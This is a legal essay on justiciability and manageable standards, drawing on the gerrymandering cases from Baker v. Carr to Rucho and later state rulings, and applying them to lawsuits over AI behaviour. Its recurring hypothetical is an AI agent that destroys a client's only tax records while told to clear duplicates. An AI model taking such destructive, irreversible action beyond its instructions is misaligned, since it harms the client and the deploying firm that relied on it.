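# Could courts find manageable standards for claims that AI systems behaved wrongly?

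## What lets a court decide a claim

A court decides a lawsuit by applying a legal standard to evidence. In most cases the standard is old and both sides accept it. Occasionally, though, American federal judges turn away a whole class of disputes because they can find no workable standard for them, as the Supreme Court did with challenges to partisan election maps in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019). Lawsuits over AI behaviour also raise the question of whether there is a workable standard, meaning a test of wrong behaviour that different judges could apply to an AI system, or to the company behind it, and get roughly the same answers.

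Suppose an accounting firm tells an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs or sending messages, with little supervision) to clear duplicate files off its server. The agent deletes the only copy of seven years of a client's tax records, and the client sues. The judge has to decide what counts as wrong behaviour. The agent may have done wrong because a careful clerk would have checked before deleting, or the fault may lie with the firm, which gave the agent the power to delete, or with the company that built the agent and sold it after too little testing. The judge also has to decide what the client must prove and with what records.

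### Which disputes federal courts will hear

A claim is justiciable if it is fit for a court to decide. A federal court must dismiss a nonjusticiable claim, however serious the wrong. This requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which gives federal judges power over "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court has based several doctrines on those two words. *The Political Question Doctrine* (Cole 2014), a report for Congress, includes among them standing, ripeness (whether the suit comes too early), mootness (whether it comes too late) and the political question doctrine.

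To have standing, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury of their own, trace it to the defendant's conduct, and show that a favourable ruling would redress it. The law professor Michael Gentithes describes in *Activist Judicial Restraints* (2026) how the concreteness requirement has become stricter. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that an injury does not become concrete merely because Congress has allowed people to sue over it. The client who lost the tax records would have little trouble establishing standing, but someone who simply dislikes the idea of software that can delete files would not have it.

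Under the political question doctrine, federal courts leave certain questions to the elected branches, sometimes because no workable legal standard exists for deciding them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Political Question Doctrine* (2022) points out that the name is misleading, since federal courts regularly handle politically charged disputes.

The modern form of the doctrine comes from *Baker v. Carr* (1962). Tennessee was still electing its legislature under a 1901 statute, although its number of eligible voters had more than quadrupled since then and the balance between counties had shifted. Voters in the counties that had lost out sued, and a lower court dismissed the case. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to two. Justice William Brennan's opinion, which Oregon State University's *Political Question Doctrine* reprints in edited form, gave six signs of a political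 question:

1. The text of the Constitution commits the issue to another branch of the federal government.
2. Judges lack "judicially discoverable and manageable standards" for resolving it.
3. A court could not decide it without first making a policy decision of a kind that clearly does not belong to judges.
4. A court could not decide it independently without showing a lack of respect for the other branches.
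5. There is an unusual need to stand by a political decision that someone has already made.
6. Several branches might give conflicting answers to one question and cause embarrassment.

One sign is enough for dismissal if the case cannot be separated from it. Brennan found none of the six in the Tennessee case. The Congressional Research Service recounts that the Court soon afterwards settled on the rule of one person, one vote, a standard for such cases that anyone could apply.

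The second and third signs bear most directly on AI, and they are easily confused. A standard can be manageable and still rest on an initial policy decision that judges ought not to make. For example, a judge might rule that an AI agent behaves wrongly if it destroys data in more than one task out of ten thousand. Any court could apply that number, and two courts with the same records would agree. But choosing the number requires deciding how much damage people should put up with in exchange for cheap clerical work, and a judge with no statute or settled custom to draw on would be making that choice alone.

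The Supreme Court very rarely dismisses a case on any of these grounds. Harvard law professor Richard Fallon, in *Political Questions and the Ultra Vires Conundrum* (2020), found only two such dismissals between the 1930s and *Rucho*, leaving aside one case without a majority opinion. One suit challenged the training and weapons of the National Guard. In the other, an impeached judge, Walter Nixon, objected that a Senate committee, rather than the full Senate, had heard the evidence against him. The Constitution assigns both matters to another branch. *Rucho* was unusual because it rested only on the lack of a standard.

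### Three ways to lose

A claim can fail because the court is not allowed to decide it, because the law gives no such claim, or because the evidence is too weak. People often confuse these reasons, and the trial court in *Baker* nearly did. It held both that it had no jurisdiction and that the complaint stated no claim, and it was unsure why the Supreme Court had rejected similar suits. Justice Brennan answered that a judge cannot call a claim nonjusticiable without examining it. The judge must examine it far enough to ask whether a court could identify the duty the plaintiff relies on, tell when someone has breached it, and devise some protection for the right.

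A claim about an AI agent's behavior can fail for different reasons. Suppose a client sues because an agent deleted a folder of tax records. If the judge concluded that no court could ever say how an AI agent ought to treat files, the claim would be nonjusticiable, however badly the agent had behaved and however good the client's proof was. If the client complained instead that the agent had sent a curt email, the judge could understand the complaint and accept all of it as true, but it would fail because no rule of law makes anyone liable for curtness. If the client sued over the deletion but could not show that the agent, rather than an employee, deleted the folder, the client would lose on the evidence. Another client with better logs may win under the same rule.

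Each failure needs a different fix. Better record-keeping helps a plaintiff who cannot prove the facts. A legislature can create a claim where none exists. If there is no standard, someone has to develop one, and that may be a judge, as happened after *Baker*.

Engineers often cannot explain why an AI model chose one action over another. This is a gap in the evidence, not in the law, and it hurts the plaintiff only if the legal test requires proof of the model's reason. If the test is whether an agent deleted files outside its instructions, the plaintiff does not need to prove why it did so.

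Fallon argues that the considerations behind a political question ruling often can't be separated from those behind an ordinary ruling on the merits. He thinks this is one reason the Supreme Court so seldom invokes the political question doctrine.

### What makes a standard manageable

A manageable standard is a legal test that different judges can apply to evidence with reasonably consistent and explainable results. The Supreme Court has never fully defined the phrase. Fallon, in *Judicially Manageable Standards and Constitutional Meaning* (2006), pieced together its meaning from the Court's opinions, and his account is the most useful one to compare with the proposals for AI.

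He starts with intelligibility, which means that a judge must be able to understand the question. Judges disagree about whether some tests meet even this requirement. Under one long-standing test, judges weigh the burden that a state law puts on interstate trade against the law's local benefits. Justice Antonin Scalia thought this was as senseless as asking "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy", but most of his colleagues kept using the test.

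A test that judges understand may still fail to sort cases. The Court once distinguished "direct" from "indirect" effects on interstate commerce. Some effects were clearly one or the other, but so many cases fell in between, with no way to decide them, that by the late 1930s a majority of the justices had given up on the distinction. According to Fallon, no amount of skill would have made this test work, unlike tests that are hard to apply but work well in skilled hands.

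Judges also consider consistency, which means predicting how lower courts would use the test. Fallon thinks much depends on whether people already agree about the underlying norm. If they do, judges can work with a word as loose as "fair", but otherwise each court will interpret it differently.

Administrability depends on whether courts can make the factual findings a test requires. During the Vietnam War, federal judges declined to say whether a particular military operation was an "escalation" because they lacked the military knowledge and the information to decide. Whether a claim is manageable can also depend on the remedy the plaintiff seeks. After members of the Ohio National Guard killed civilians at Kent State University, one group of plaintiffs asked for a court order changing how the Guard organised and supervised its troops, and the Supreme Court had that suit dismissed as a political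 question. Other plaintiffs sued for money over the same incident, and the Court found no justiciability problem with their claims.

Last, the test must roughly fit the legal right it enforces. Courts reviewing prison discipline ask whether "some evidence" supported the punishment, which they can easily check from the file. Officials who knowingly punished an innocent inmate could pass that test while plainly violating the inmate's right to due process. Courts accept this gap in order to have a workable rule, but they will not accept a test that has no connection to the right, however easy it is to apply.

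None of these criteria has a fixed threshold. Fallon argues that the justices ultimately ask whether hearing such cases would do more good than harm, and that they tolerate more vagueness when the right at stake is clear and important. He notes the irony that this judgment is itself too open-ended to meet any demand for manageable standards. Lawyers therefore cannot use a checklist to determine whether a proposed AI standard is manageable. They can identify its strengths and weaknesses, but a court's willingness to tolerate the weaknesses will depend partly on how important it thinks the claim is.

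A test can be manageable without being precise. Fallon gives the example of a speed limit. "No driving at unreasonably unsafe speeds" leaves much more to judgment than "No driving over sixty-five miles per hour", but people who knew the road and the weather would usually agree on whether a driver had broken it. Courts apply such tests every day. They look at all the circumstances to decide whether police had probable cause, and they ask about "fair play and substantial justice" to decide whether a defendant may have to answer a suit in a distant state.

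Fallon was writing about constitutional law, where a court may be striking down the work of elected officials. Gentithes argues that the Supreme Court has since made manageability a separate requirement for constitutional claims, and he objects that this lets judges avoid cases simply because they are hard. Whether the requirement should apply to ordinary suits for damages is a different question. Most of those suits rest on rules that judges wrote and have long refined.

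### Negligence and product defects

The main such rule is negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. The plaintiff has to show that four things are each more likely true than not.

The defendant must have owed the plaintiff a duty of care. An accounting firm plainly owes one to its client, but it is less clear whether the company that built the agent owes one to a stranger several contracts away. The defendant must have breached that duty by taking less than reasonable care. The breach must have caused the harm, which means that the records would have survived without it and that their loss is the sort of result that made the conduct careless. The plaintiff must also have suffered actual damage. If the firm finds a backup the next morning, the client has very little to sue over.

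The search for a standard mostly concerns breach. "Reasonable care" is about as vague as "unreasonably unsafe speeds", but jurors can apply it for much the same reason. They know how careful drivers behave, and when the defendant is a surgeon, other surgeons can testify about what careful surgeons do. Far fewer people have a settled idea of how a careful company tests an AI agent, or how much a careful user checks its work.

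A plaintiff can also recover under product liability law for a design defect. This is a flaw in the maker's plan for the product, so it is present in every unit, and it makes the product unreasonably dangerous.

### Models, agents, developers and deployers

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training rather than from engineers writing out its behaviour line by line. Engineers feed it enormous amounts of text and other data, adjust it automatically until its output improves, and then train it further towards the conduct they want. They can test the result, but they cannot read through it like ordinary code and find the line that deletes files. The model may also respond differently when given the same request twice, so a single good or bad result is only weak evidence of how it usually behaves.

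A model by itself only produces output, such as text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to software that acts on that output. The model receives a task and proposes a step, such as listing the files in a folder. The software carries out the step and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. This repeats until the job is finished or something stops it. The harm an agent can do therefore depends heavily on which files, accounts and programs it can reach.

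The developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model and decides how to test and release it. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system. One company may be both, and there are often other firms between them, such as a software house that builds an accounting product on a model it rents. An AI agent is not a person in American law and cannot be sued, so the client has to sue the people or companies that developed, supplied or deployed it. The developer may have seen agents delete the wrong files during testing and released the model anyway. The accounting firm may have let the agent work on its only copy of the records.

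## How the gerrymandering cases looked for a standard

Politicians gerrymander when they draw election districts to favour their own party. In most American states the legislature draws the districts, so those who approve a skewed map often gain from it. They can "pack" the other party's voters into a few districts, which that party wins by needlessly large margins. They can also "crack" those voters, spreading them over many districts so that they have a majority in none.

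One person, one vote had given the Supreme Court a simple rule for districts of unequal population. Partisan maps were harder to judge because some partisanship is legal. In *Gaffney v. Cummings* (1973), the justices upheld a Connecticut plan drawn to give each party roughly its share of safe seats. After that, a plaintiff had to prove that mapmakers had gone too far in considering politics, not just that they had considered it. The justices spent the next 46 years looking for a way to decide how far was too far.

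### Bandemer and Vieth

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Davis v. Bandemer* (1986), Indiana Democrats complained that Republicans had packed their voters into some districts and split them across others. Six justices agreed that federal courts could hear the claim, but they disagreed about how to decide it. Four wanted proof of intentional discrimination against a political group and of an actual discriminatory effect on it. Two would have asked whether the mapmakers had distorted the boundaries deliberately and arbitrarily for illegitimate ends. The other three justices thought that the Constitution supplied no manageable standard. The plaintiffs lost, and lower courts were left without a majority test for deciding such claims. Chief Justice John Roberts later recounted this split in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), quoting Justice Lewis Powell's remark that there was "no 'Court' for a standard".

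In the next major case, *Vieth v. Jubelirer* (2004), Pennsylvania Democrats said that the legislature had ignored all the traditional criteria for drawing districts, such as keeping to local government boundaries. Justice Antonin Scalia and three colleagues wanted the Court to stop looking for a standard. Scalia wrote that "fairness" would not work as one because it would not show legislators where their discretion ended or restrain judges. The four dissenters proposed three different tests.

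Justice Anthony Kennedy, who had the deciding vote, agreed that the plaintiffs should lose, since he knew of no neutral principles for drawing boundaries and no rules to limit the judges who intervened. But he refused to close the courts to all such claims, because "in another case a standard might emerge". That standard would have to rest on a "limited and precise rationale" and be "clear, manageable, and politically neutral". Gentithes notes in *Gobbledygook* (2020) that Kennedy expected mapmakers to use computers to draw stronger gerrymanders, but thought the same technology might show exactly how much a map burdened voters.

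Political scientists took this as an invitation, and over the next fifteen years they offered the Court several ways of measuring a map.

### Partisan symmetry

A map has partisan symmetry if supporters of each party can turn their votes into seats with equal ease. The Utah Third Judicial District Court's *Ruling and Order* (2025), from a later redistricting case, uses this definition. Symmetry does not require proportional results. A map may give a party with 55% of the vote 65% of the seats, as long as the other party would get the same share of seats with the same vote.

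Suppose a state has five districts of 100 voters each. Party A beats Party B by 60 to 40 in three districts and loses by 30 to 70 in the other two, so it wins three of the five seats with 240 of the 500 votes, or 48%. If A gained four points in every district, the parties' statewide totals would swap. A would win the same three districts by 64 to 36 and lose the other two by 34 to 66. The map favours A because B would then win only two seats with 48% of the vote, whereas A won three with the same share.

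A common version of this test, called partisan bias, measures how far a party's share of seats would be from half if the vote were tied. If A gains two points in every district, it has half the vote but still wins three of the five seats, ten percentage points more than half. Another measure, the mean-median difference, is the gap between A's average share across the districts (48%) and its share in the middle district (60%). A large gap can be a sign that mapmakers packed B's voters.

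A group of political scientists that included Gary King and Jonathan Katz proposed the symmetry test to the Court in *League of United Latin American Citizens v. Perry* (*LULAC*, 2006). The Texas legislature had redrawn the state's congressional map mid-decade, and the plaintiffs argued that it could not do so purely for partisan gain. Kennedy answered that they still had to show, by some reliable standard, that the map burdened voters' representation. He did not dismiss symmetry altogether, but he was wary of striking down a map over the result of a hypothetical election. The five-district example shows the difficulty, because it assumes that voters everywhere shift by the same amount, which real voters seldom do. Once again, no test won a majority.

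### The efficiency gap

The efficiency gap can be calculated from votes actually cast. The law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos and the political scientist Eric McGhee set it out in a 2015 article. A party wastes every vote it gets in a district it loses and every vote beyond what it needs in a district it wins. The efficiency gap is the difference between the two parties' wasted votes, divided by all votes cast.

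In the five-district state, 50 votes is the winning line, so the count goes like this:

| Districts | A's wasted votes | B's wasted votes |
|---|---|---|
| Three that A wins 60–40 | 3 × 10 = 30 | 3 × 40 = 120 |
| Two that A loses 30–70 | 2 × 30 = 60 | 2 × 20 = 40 |
| Total | 90 | 160 |

B wastes 70 more votes than A. Dividing 70 by the 500 total votes gives an efficiency gap of 14% in A's favour. The Utah Third Judicial District Court sets the number of votes needed to win at half the votes plus one, which would make this gap 14.2%.

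When every district has the same turnout, a party's gap equals (seat share − 50%) − 2 × (vote share − 50%). For A this is 10 − 2 × (−2), which again gives 14. The gap is zero when a party with 55% of the vote wins 60% of the seats, so the measure builds in a bonus for the winner and does not demand proportional representation. It breaks down in very one-sided states. A party with 75% of the vote would need every seat to bring the gap to zero, and a party with 80% could win every seat and still appear disadvantaged. Stephanopoulos and McGhee acknowledged that the measure might not work when a party's vote share is above 75%.

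When there are few districts, a small shift in votes can also change the gap sharply. If A had won one of its three districts by only 51 to 49, the gap would be 17.6% in A's favour. If two of A's voters in that district then switched sides, A would lose the seat and the gap would become 1.6% in B's favour. An expert can reduce this problem by averaging the gap over many past elections, as one did in Utah.

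Courts need a cut-off even when the number is stable. In his 2021 essay *Rucho Is Right—But for the Wrong Reasons*, the Georgetown law professor Louis Michael Seidman explains that Stephanopoulos and McGhee proposed a limit of two seats for a state's congressional delegation and 8% for a state legislature. The imaginary map's gap of 14% amounts to 0.7 of a seat in a five-seat delegation, so the map would be acceptable for Congress but not for a state legislature.

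The efficiency gap reached the Supreme Court in *Gill v. Whitford* (2018), a challenge to Wisconsin's legislative map. The plaintiffs suggested setting the threshold for scrutiny between 7% and 10%. At the hearing Roberts called such measures "sociological gobbledygook" and said that an intelligent man on the street would think them baloney. The Court ruled only on standing. A voter who claimed that a map had diluted her vote had to show that she lived in a packed or cracked district, which she could not do with a statewide figure. The justices sent the case back without deciding whether any standard existed, and Kennedy retired that summer.

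### Ensembles and the maps in Rucho

The following year's decision covered two maps, one drawn by each party. In North Carolina, Republican leaders told their mapmaker to keep the state's congressional delegation at ten Republicans and three Democrats, and the redistricting committee adopted "Partisan Advantage" as an official criterion. Representative David Lewis said he had chosen that split because he did not think an eleven-to-two map was possible. Republicans won ten seats in 2016 with 53% of the vote.

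In Maryland, Democrats set out to take the Sixth District from the Republicans. The district had about 10,000 too many residents, but mapmakers moved roughly 360,000 people out and 350,000 in. This left the district with about 66,000 fewer registered Republicans and 24,000 more registered Democrats. Democrats won the seat in all four elections from 2012 to 2018.

The most striking evidence in North Carolina came from ensembles, which are large sets of computer-drawn maps used to show whether the real map is an outlier. An expert has a computer draw thousands of maps that follow the state's rules for districts, such as equal population and compact shapes, without any information about how people vote. The expert then uses votes from past elections to work out how many seats each party would have won under each map, and sees where the real map falls in the range. Because every map has the same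 voters in the same places, the comparison already accounts for any clustering of Democrats in cities.

Jowei Chen, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, drew 3,000 maps using the North Carolina committee's criteria except partisan advantage. Democrats would have won at least one more seat under all of them than under the real map, and three or four more under 77% of them. A second expert drew 24,518 maps using more generic criteria. Democrats would have won at least one more seat under more than 99% of those maps, and at least two more under more than 70%.

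The trial courts in both states used much the same test. Plaintiffs had to prove that the mapmakers' main purpose was to entrench their own party by diluting the other side's votes, and that the lines substantially had that effect. The state could then defend its map by giving a legitimate reason for it, but both maps failed the test.

### The majority's objections

The Supreme Court threw out both rulings by five votes to four. In the majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Roberts accepted that the maps were "highly partisan, by any measure" but ordered the lower courts to dismiss the suits.

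Roberts's main objection was that people do not agree on what a fair map is. Some want as many competitive districts as possible, but then a party with a small statewide lead could win nearly every seat. Others want each party to have its share of safe seats, but mapmakers can achieve this only by packing and cracking, and voters in the other party's safe districts have little chance of electing a candidate they support. A third group would stick to traditional criteria such as compactness and the protection of incumbents. But compact districts pack city voters together, and protecting incumbents preserves the existing partisan balance, so these criteria are not neutral either. Roberts found nothing in the Constitution that would let a judge choose among these ideas.

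In Rucho v. Common Cause (2019), Chief Justice Roberts suspected that the plaintiffs wanted proportional representation, which the Constitution does not require. He gave an early example of a disproportionate result from Alabama, where the Whigs won 43% of the vote in 1840 but no seats in Congress.

Roberts saw no way to answer "How much is too much?" even if courts agreed on what fairness meant. If a five-to-three split of seats would best match the votes, a court would still have to say whether a legislature could choose six to two. Other districting claims avoid this difficulty. Under one person, one vote, the target is equal population, and a plaintiff in a racial gerrymandering case asks the court to eliminate a racial classification. But a court cannot order partisanship removed from a process that the Constitution gives to politicians.

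Roberts also distrusted predictions. The North Carolina trial court had required proof that the map's effect was likely to last through later elections. In Indiana, Democrats gained seats within months of losing *Bandemer* and controlled the chamber by 1990. Pennsylvania Democrats went from a 12–7 minority of the congressional delegation to an 11–8 majority two years after *Vieth*. These examples are a good reason to avoid any test that depends on how people will vote years later, but they are less of a problem for the ensembles, which apply votes already cast to different maps.

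### Kagan's baseline

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, answered that judges could compare the actual map with the maps that the state's geography and its own districting criteria, other than partisan gain, would normally produce. Those maps would serve as the baseline, so judges would not need a theory of fairness.

Kagan compared Maryland with Massachusetts. Republicans win about 35% of the statewide vote in both. In Massachusetts they are spread so evenly that ordinary compact districts elect only Democrats, but in Maryland they live in clusters, so such districts would naturally elect some Republicans. A judge who believed in proportional representation would object to both states' delegations, while a judge following Kagan's approach would object only to Maryland's, because mapmakers there had overridden the state's geography and its districting criteria.

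Her "first-cut answer" to how much is too much was "This much is too much". North Carolina's map was more skewed than all 3,000 alternatives, so a court could strike it down without deciding where to draw the line in closer cases. For those, she would have kept the trial courts' requirements of a predominant purpose and a substantial effect. She expected courts to strike down only extreme maps under these requirements. Once politicians knew that courts would review their maps, they would stop boasting about their aims, and plaintiffs would have to prove intent from effects so severe that nothing else explained them.

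Roberts replied that the baseline would change from state to state and year to year, and that the gerrymanderers would set it. The same map could be lawful or unlawful depending on its authors' stated aims. This is a weakness, but it made little difference in North Carolina, where the second expert's generic criteria gave nearly the same result as the committee's own. It would matter more in a close case, or where a legislature chose its criteria with the outcome in mind.

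They also disagreed about matters of degree. Kagan pointed out that judges constantly decide whether a harm is "substantial", as in antitrust cases. Roberts accepted this but said that judges in such cases usually have a statute, a constitutional provision or the common law to guide them. Negligence is part of the common law, which judges make, so his objection is much weaker against an ordinary suit for damages than against a new constitutional claim.

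### A defender and a critic

Seidman defends the result in *Rucho* but calls Roberts's opinion "dreadful". He argues that the justices make up tests all the time, and that some are openly arbitrary. For example, police who arrest someone without a warrant generally have 48 hours to get a judge's finding of probable cause, and state legislative districts are presumptively equal if their populations differ by less than 10%. Neither number is in the Constitution. Seidman thinks the efficiency gap and Kagan's test were both good enough for the justices to use if they had wanted to.

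He would still rather they did not. Americans disagree about what democracy requires, and he does not trust this Supreme Court to decide for them. It might have adopted a test so weak that almost any map would pass, or ruled that efforts to treat the parties fairly were unconstitutional. He notes that the Court never struck down a map for partisanship in the years when it could hear such claims. His case for *Rucho* depends on who would apply the standard, and someone who trusts the justices more could accept most of his essay and reach the opposite conclusion.

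Gentithes thinks the Court kept changing its demands. In *Gill*, Roberts mocked the plaintiffs' numbers. A year later he found the proposed tests too vague and asked whether a map could be 20%, 40% or 60% away from the median. Gentithes would have judges first ask whether a problem is serious enough to need the courts and, if it is, accept a rough standard and let lawyers and experts improve it. The response to Kennedy's invitation gives this idea some support, since the evidence before the Court was far better in 2019 than in 2004.

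But Roberts's two complaints are compatible. Nobody can derive a limit of 7% from the Constitution, even though it is precise. Judges could use better statistics to measure how unusual a map was, but not to establish a legal rule against unusual maps.

### What state courts did with the same evidence

Roberts pointed out that state constitutions and statutes could supply the standards missing from the federal Constitution. State judges had already begun to use them. In 2018 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down the state's congressional map under a clause that requires only that elections "shall be free and equal". The evidence included 1,000 maps simulated by Chen. The court held that mapmakers violate the clause when they put partisan advantage ahead of neutral criteria such as compactness and keeping counties whole. Kagan asked why federal judges could not do as much with the federal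 Constitution, since the Pennsylvania clause is so brief.

North Carolina's Supreme Court then gave both answers. In February 2022 it struck down new maps by four votes to three, with Democrats in the majority, and suggested that a plan with an efficiency gap below 7% could be presumed lawful. That November's elections gave Republicans a 5–2 majority on the court. In April 2023 the new majority overruled the decision, although neither the state constitution nor the statistics had changed. It held, largely for Roberts's reasons, that state courts could not hear such claims either.

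The South Carolina Supreme Court also refused to decide a partisan gerrymandering claim, dismissing *League of Women Voters of South Carolina v. Alexander* (2025) as a political question. Republican legislators had openly drawn a congressional map to strengthen their hold on one district, raising their projected share of its vote by 1.36 points to 54.39%. The plaintiffs relied partly on a clause guaranteeing free and open elections, which resembles Pennsylvania's. The vote to dismiss was five to none, according to the League of Women Voters of South Carolina's *S.C. Supreme Court green-lights partisan gerrymandered maps* (2025).

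The legislators' openness had already helped them in federal court. In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a claim that the same map was a racial gerrymander, because the evidence pointed to party rather than race. It added that, as far as the federal Constitution is concerned, "a legislature may pursue partisan ends". This statement came closer to the permission Seidman had feared than *Rucho* did, since *Rucho* had said the Court did not condone excessive gerrymandering.

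A written ban on partisan mapmaking helps courts, though it does not guarantee a particular result. Florida's constitution forbids mapmakers from drawing districts with the intent to favour or disfavour a party, and in 2015 the state's Supreme Court used that provision to strike down a congressional map. Roberts cited the case as an example of what states could do. In June 2026 the same court let Florida use a new Republican-drawn map in the midterm elections, according to the Associated Press' *Florida court allows use of new US House districts drawn by Republicans* (2026).

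Utah provides the most detailed recent example. In 2018 its voters passed Proposition 4, which bans maps that "purposefully or unduly" favour a party, ranks the neutral criteria for drawing districts, and calls for the best available statistical methods. The legislature repealed it in 2020, but in August 2025 Judge Dianna Gibson held the repeal unconstitutional. In October the legislature passed a new congressional map, called Map C, and a statute that made partisan bias the decisive test of a map.

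That test works badly in Utah. Under the statute, a map for the state's four seats passes only if each party would win two of them in a tied election. Utah's Democrats are a small minority concentrated in Salt Lake County, where a natural map gives them one seat. Such a map usually fails because they still wouldn't win a second seat in a tie. To pass, a map has to split the county's Democrats between two districts, and they then lose both in real elections. The test therefore approved maps with four Republican seats and rejected most maps with three. Scholars call this the Utah paradox. Katz, one of the political scientists behind the symmetry brief in *LULAC*, testified for the legislature, but he had conceded in a 2023 paper that Utah's Republican lawmakers would prefer this measure. The statute also capped the mean-median difference at 2%, and only six of 10,000 neutral maps met that limit.

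Gibson had to choose between rival ensembles as well. Chen, testifying for the plaintiffs, drew those 10,000 maps to follow Proposition 4's criteria in their ranked order. Sean Trende, the legislature's expert, drew two sets of 100,000. His program ignored the borders of several counties, including Salt Lake, and nearly half the maps in one set contained districts in disconnected pieces. The more his maps divided counties, the less often they contained a Democratic-leaning district. Gibson relied on Chen's ensemble, under which Map C was more Republican than over 99% of the alternatives. In November she blocked the statute and Map C and adopted one of the plaintiffs' maps. The Utah Third Judicial District Court's *Final Judgment* (2026), which she entered that January, decided part of the case for the plaintiffs and left other claims pending.

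In the Utah case, politicians did choose a baseline that suited them, as Roberts had feared. Judge Gibson was able to deal with the problem by checking each expert's work against criteria that voters had enacted, and cross-examination exposed the errors. She did not rely on a single number. Experts on both sides had told her to use several measures together, and even Katz advised against a rigid cut-off.

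Other courts decided redistricting cases in 2026 without needing to measure partisanship. In September the Missouri Supreme Court blocked a new Republican-drawn map for that year's election and ordered a referendum on it, according to Roll Call's *Missouri and Maryland high courts hand Democrats a pair of redistricting wins* (2026). On the same day Maryland's Supreme Court let a proposed amendment on redistricting go to the voters but ordered officials to rewrite its misleading wording. The U.S. Supreme Court later refused to restore Missouri's new map because doing so "would usher in electoral chaos", as quoted in CBS News' *Supreme Court again blocks Missouri's new congressional map* (2026).

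### Three demands on a standard

The gerrymandering cases leave anyone proposing a new legal standard with three demands to meet.

The standard needs a baseline drawn from law, a lawful or normal state with which a court can compare the defendant's conduct. A judge's own idea of a fair map does not qualify. Criteria the defendant wrote are better, but the defendant can write them to suit itself. The strongest baseline is a ranked list of criteria in a binding statute. Gibson had such a list, and it gave her a reason to prefer one expert's 10,000 maps to another's 200,000.

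A standard also needs a threshold, the point at which a departure from the baseline becomes unlawful. The threshold can be a number, even a somewhat arbitrary one like the 48-hour rule, or a word such as "substantial" that judges make more precise over time. A court can condemn an extreme case before it settles exactly where the line is, as Kagan wanted to do. But people need to be able to tell roughly where the line is before they act, and Scalia objected that they could not do so under a "fairness" standard.

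Finally, the measure must not depend on the judge's politics. Judges appointed or elected by different parties should usually reach the same result on the same evidence, and in North Carolina they did not. Using numbers does not solve this by itself: Utah's legislature wrote an exact formula that any judge could apply, and it favoured the party that chose it. A company that picked the tests for its own AI system could similarly bias the results in its own favour.

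## Grounds on which a court could decline an AI case

The voters in *Rucho* challenged acts of state government and relied only on the Constitution. Most people who sue over AI sue a company, usually under state tort law, which makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause. A company that cited *Rucho* to end such a suit would have to explain why these differences don't matter.

### Suing a company instead of a state

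Justice Brennan wrote in *Baker v. Carr* that the political question doctrine is "primarily a function of the separation of powers". When a client sues an accounting firm over deleted tax records, the judge does not have to overrule Congress, the President or a state legislature.

Tort law also gives judges the authority that Roberts could not find in the Constitution, and if a state's highest court demands too much of AI developers, the legislature can change the rule by statute. A bad constitutional standard for election maps would have been much harder to undo, since only the Supreme Court or a constitutional amendment could have removed it.

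In tort cases, juries decide "how much is too much." The judge tells the jurors that a company had to take reasonable care, and they decide whether its testing fell short. Two juries may reach different verdicts on similar facts. Courts tolerate this within limits, and a judge can take the decision away from the jury if the evidence could reasonably support only one side.

Article III does not bind state courts, so each state decides which disputes its judges will hear. A company may therefore gain little by persuading a federal judge that a claim is nonjusticiable. If the company moved the case from state court to federal court and the federal court lacks jurisdiction, the judge generally has to send it back.

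### The case for extending *Rucho*

A developer's lawyer could still make a serious argument from Roberts's opinion. People agree far less about how much risk a developer may take in releasing a powerful model than they do about careful driving. Some would hold back any model that might help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Others think people die when delay slows medical research, or that delay lets a foreign rival get ahead. Roberts refused to choose among competing ideas of a fair map, and the lawyer would say that a jury asked about a "reasonable" release has to choose among competing views of acceptable risk. That choice is an initial policy decision, and the need for one is Brennan's third sign that a court should decline a case.

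Some recent judicial writing supports this argument. Gentithes cites Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote in his dissent in the abortion case *June Medical Services v. Russo* (2020) that an administrable test "lies at the heart of what makes a case justiciable". Lower courts also use the political question doctrine far more than the Supreme Court does. Gentithes cites a study by the law professors Curtis Bradley and Eric Posner of 1,200 lower-court cases from 1962 to 2022 that mentioned the doctrine. In a random sample of these cases, judges had dismissed more than half on this ground, and over half of those dismissals relied on reasons such as the lack of a manageable standard. A few of the dismissals concerned nuisance or employment law. But the study covers only cases that mentioned the doctrine, and nobody raises it in most tort suits.

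The argument is weak against the client who lost the tax records, because the jury has to decide whether an accounting firm should have kept a backup, not how quickly society should adopt AI. The argument is much stronger if the plaintiff says that releasing the model was itself wrongful, that everyone in the state is at risk, and that a judge should set conditions for every later release. Cities and states have brought claims on that scale against oil and power companies.

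### What happened to the climate suits

The first climate plaintiffs relied mainly on public nuisance, a tort that covers unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public. Many sued under federal common law, the small body of federal rules made by judges, which includes rules on pollution that crosses state lines. *Climate Change, Constitutional Consignment, and the Political Question Doctrine* (May, 2008) found that every federal court to consider such claims by then had dismissed them as political questions. In a case against power companies, a New York judge wrote of the "transcendently legislative nature of this litigation". A California judge would not enter the "global warming thicket" in a suit against carmakers. In *Comer v. Murphy Oil* (2007), a Mississippi judge dismissed claims by victims of Hurricane Katrina on the same ground.

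*Kivalina v. ExxonMobil* (2009) is the dismissal that would help an AI developer most. Kivalina, an Alaskan village whose land the sea is eroding, sued energy companies for the cost of moving. The trial judge reasoned that a jury would have to weigh the benefits of energy against the risk of flooding, decide what level of emissions would have been acceptable, and decide who should pay for global warming. She saw no legal standard for any of these decisions. A developer could make nearly the same argument about the benefits of AI and the risk of misuse.

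May thought the trial judges were wrong. Courts had handled pollution across state lines for a century, as in Georgia's 1907 case over fumes from copper smelters in Tennessee. If climate plaintiffs could not show that the harm was unreasonable, they should lose for that reason after both sides had gathered evidence, rather than on a political question ruling, which ends the case before either side has to produce any.

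The appeals courts gave the trial judges little support. In 2009 the federal appeals court in New York revived the power company case, treating it as an ordinary tort suit. An appeals panel also revived *Comer*. The full court agreed to rehear that case but then lost its quorum because too many judges had to step aside, which left the trial court's dismissal in place.

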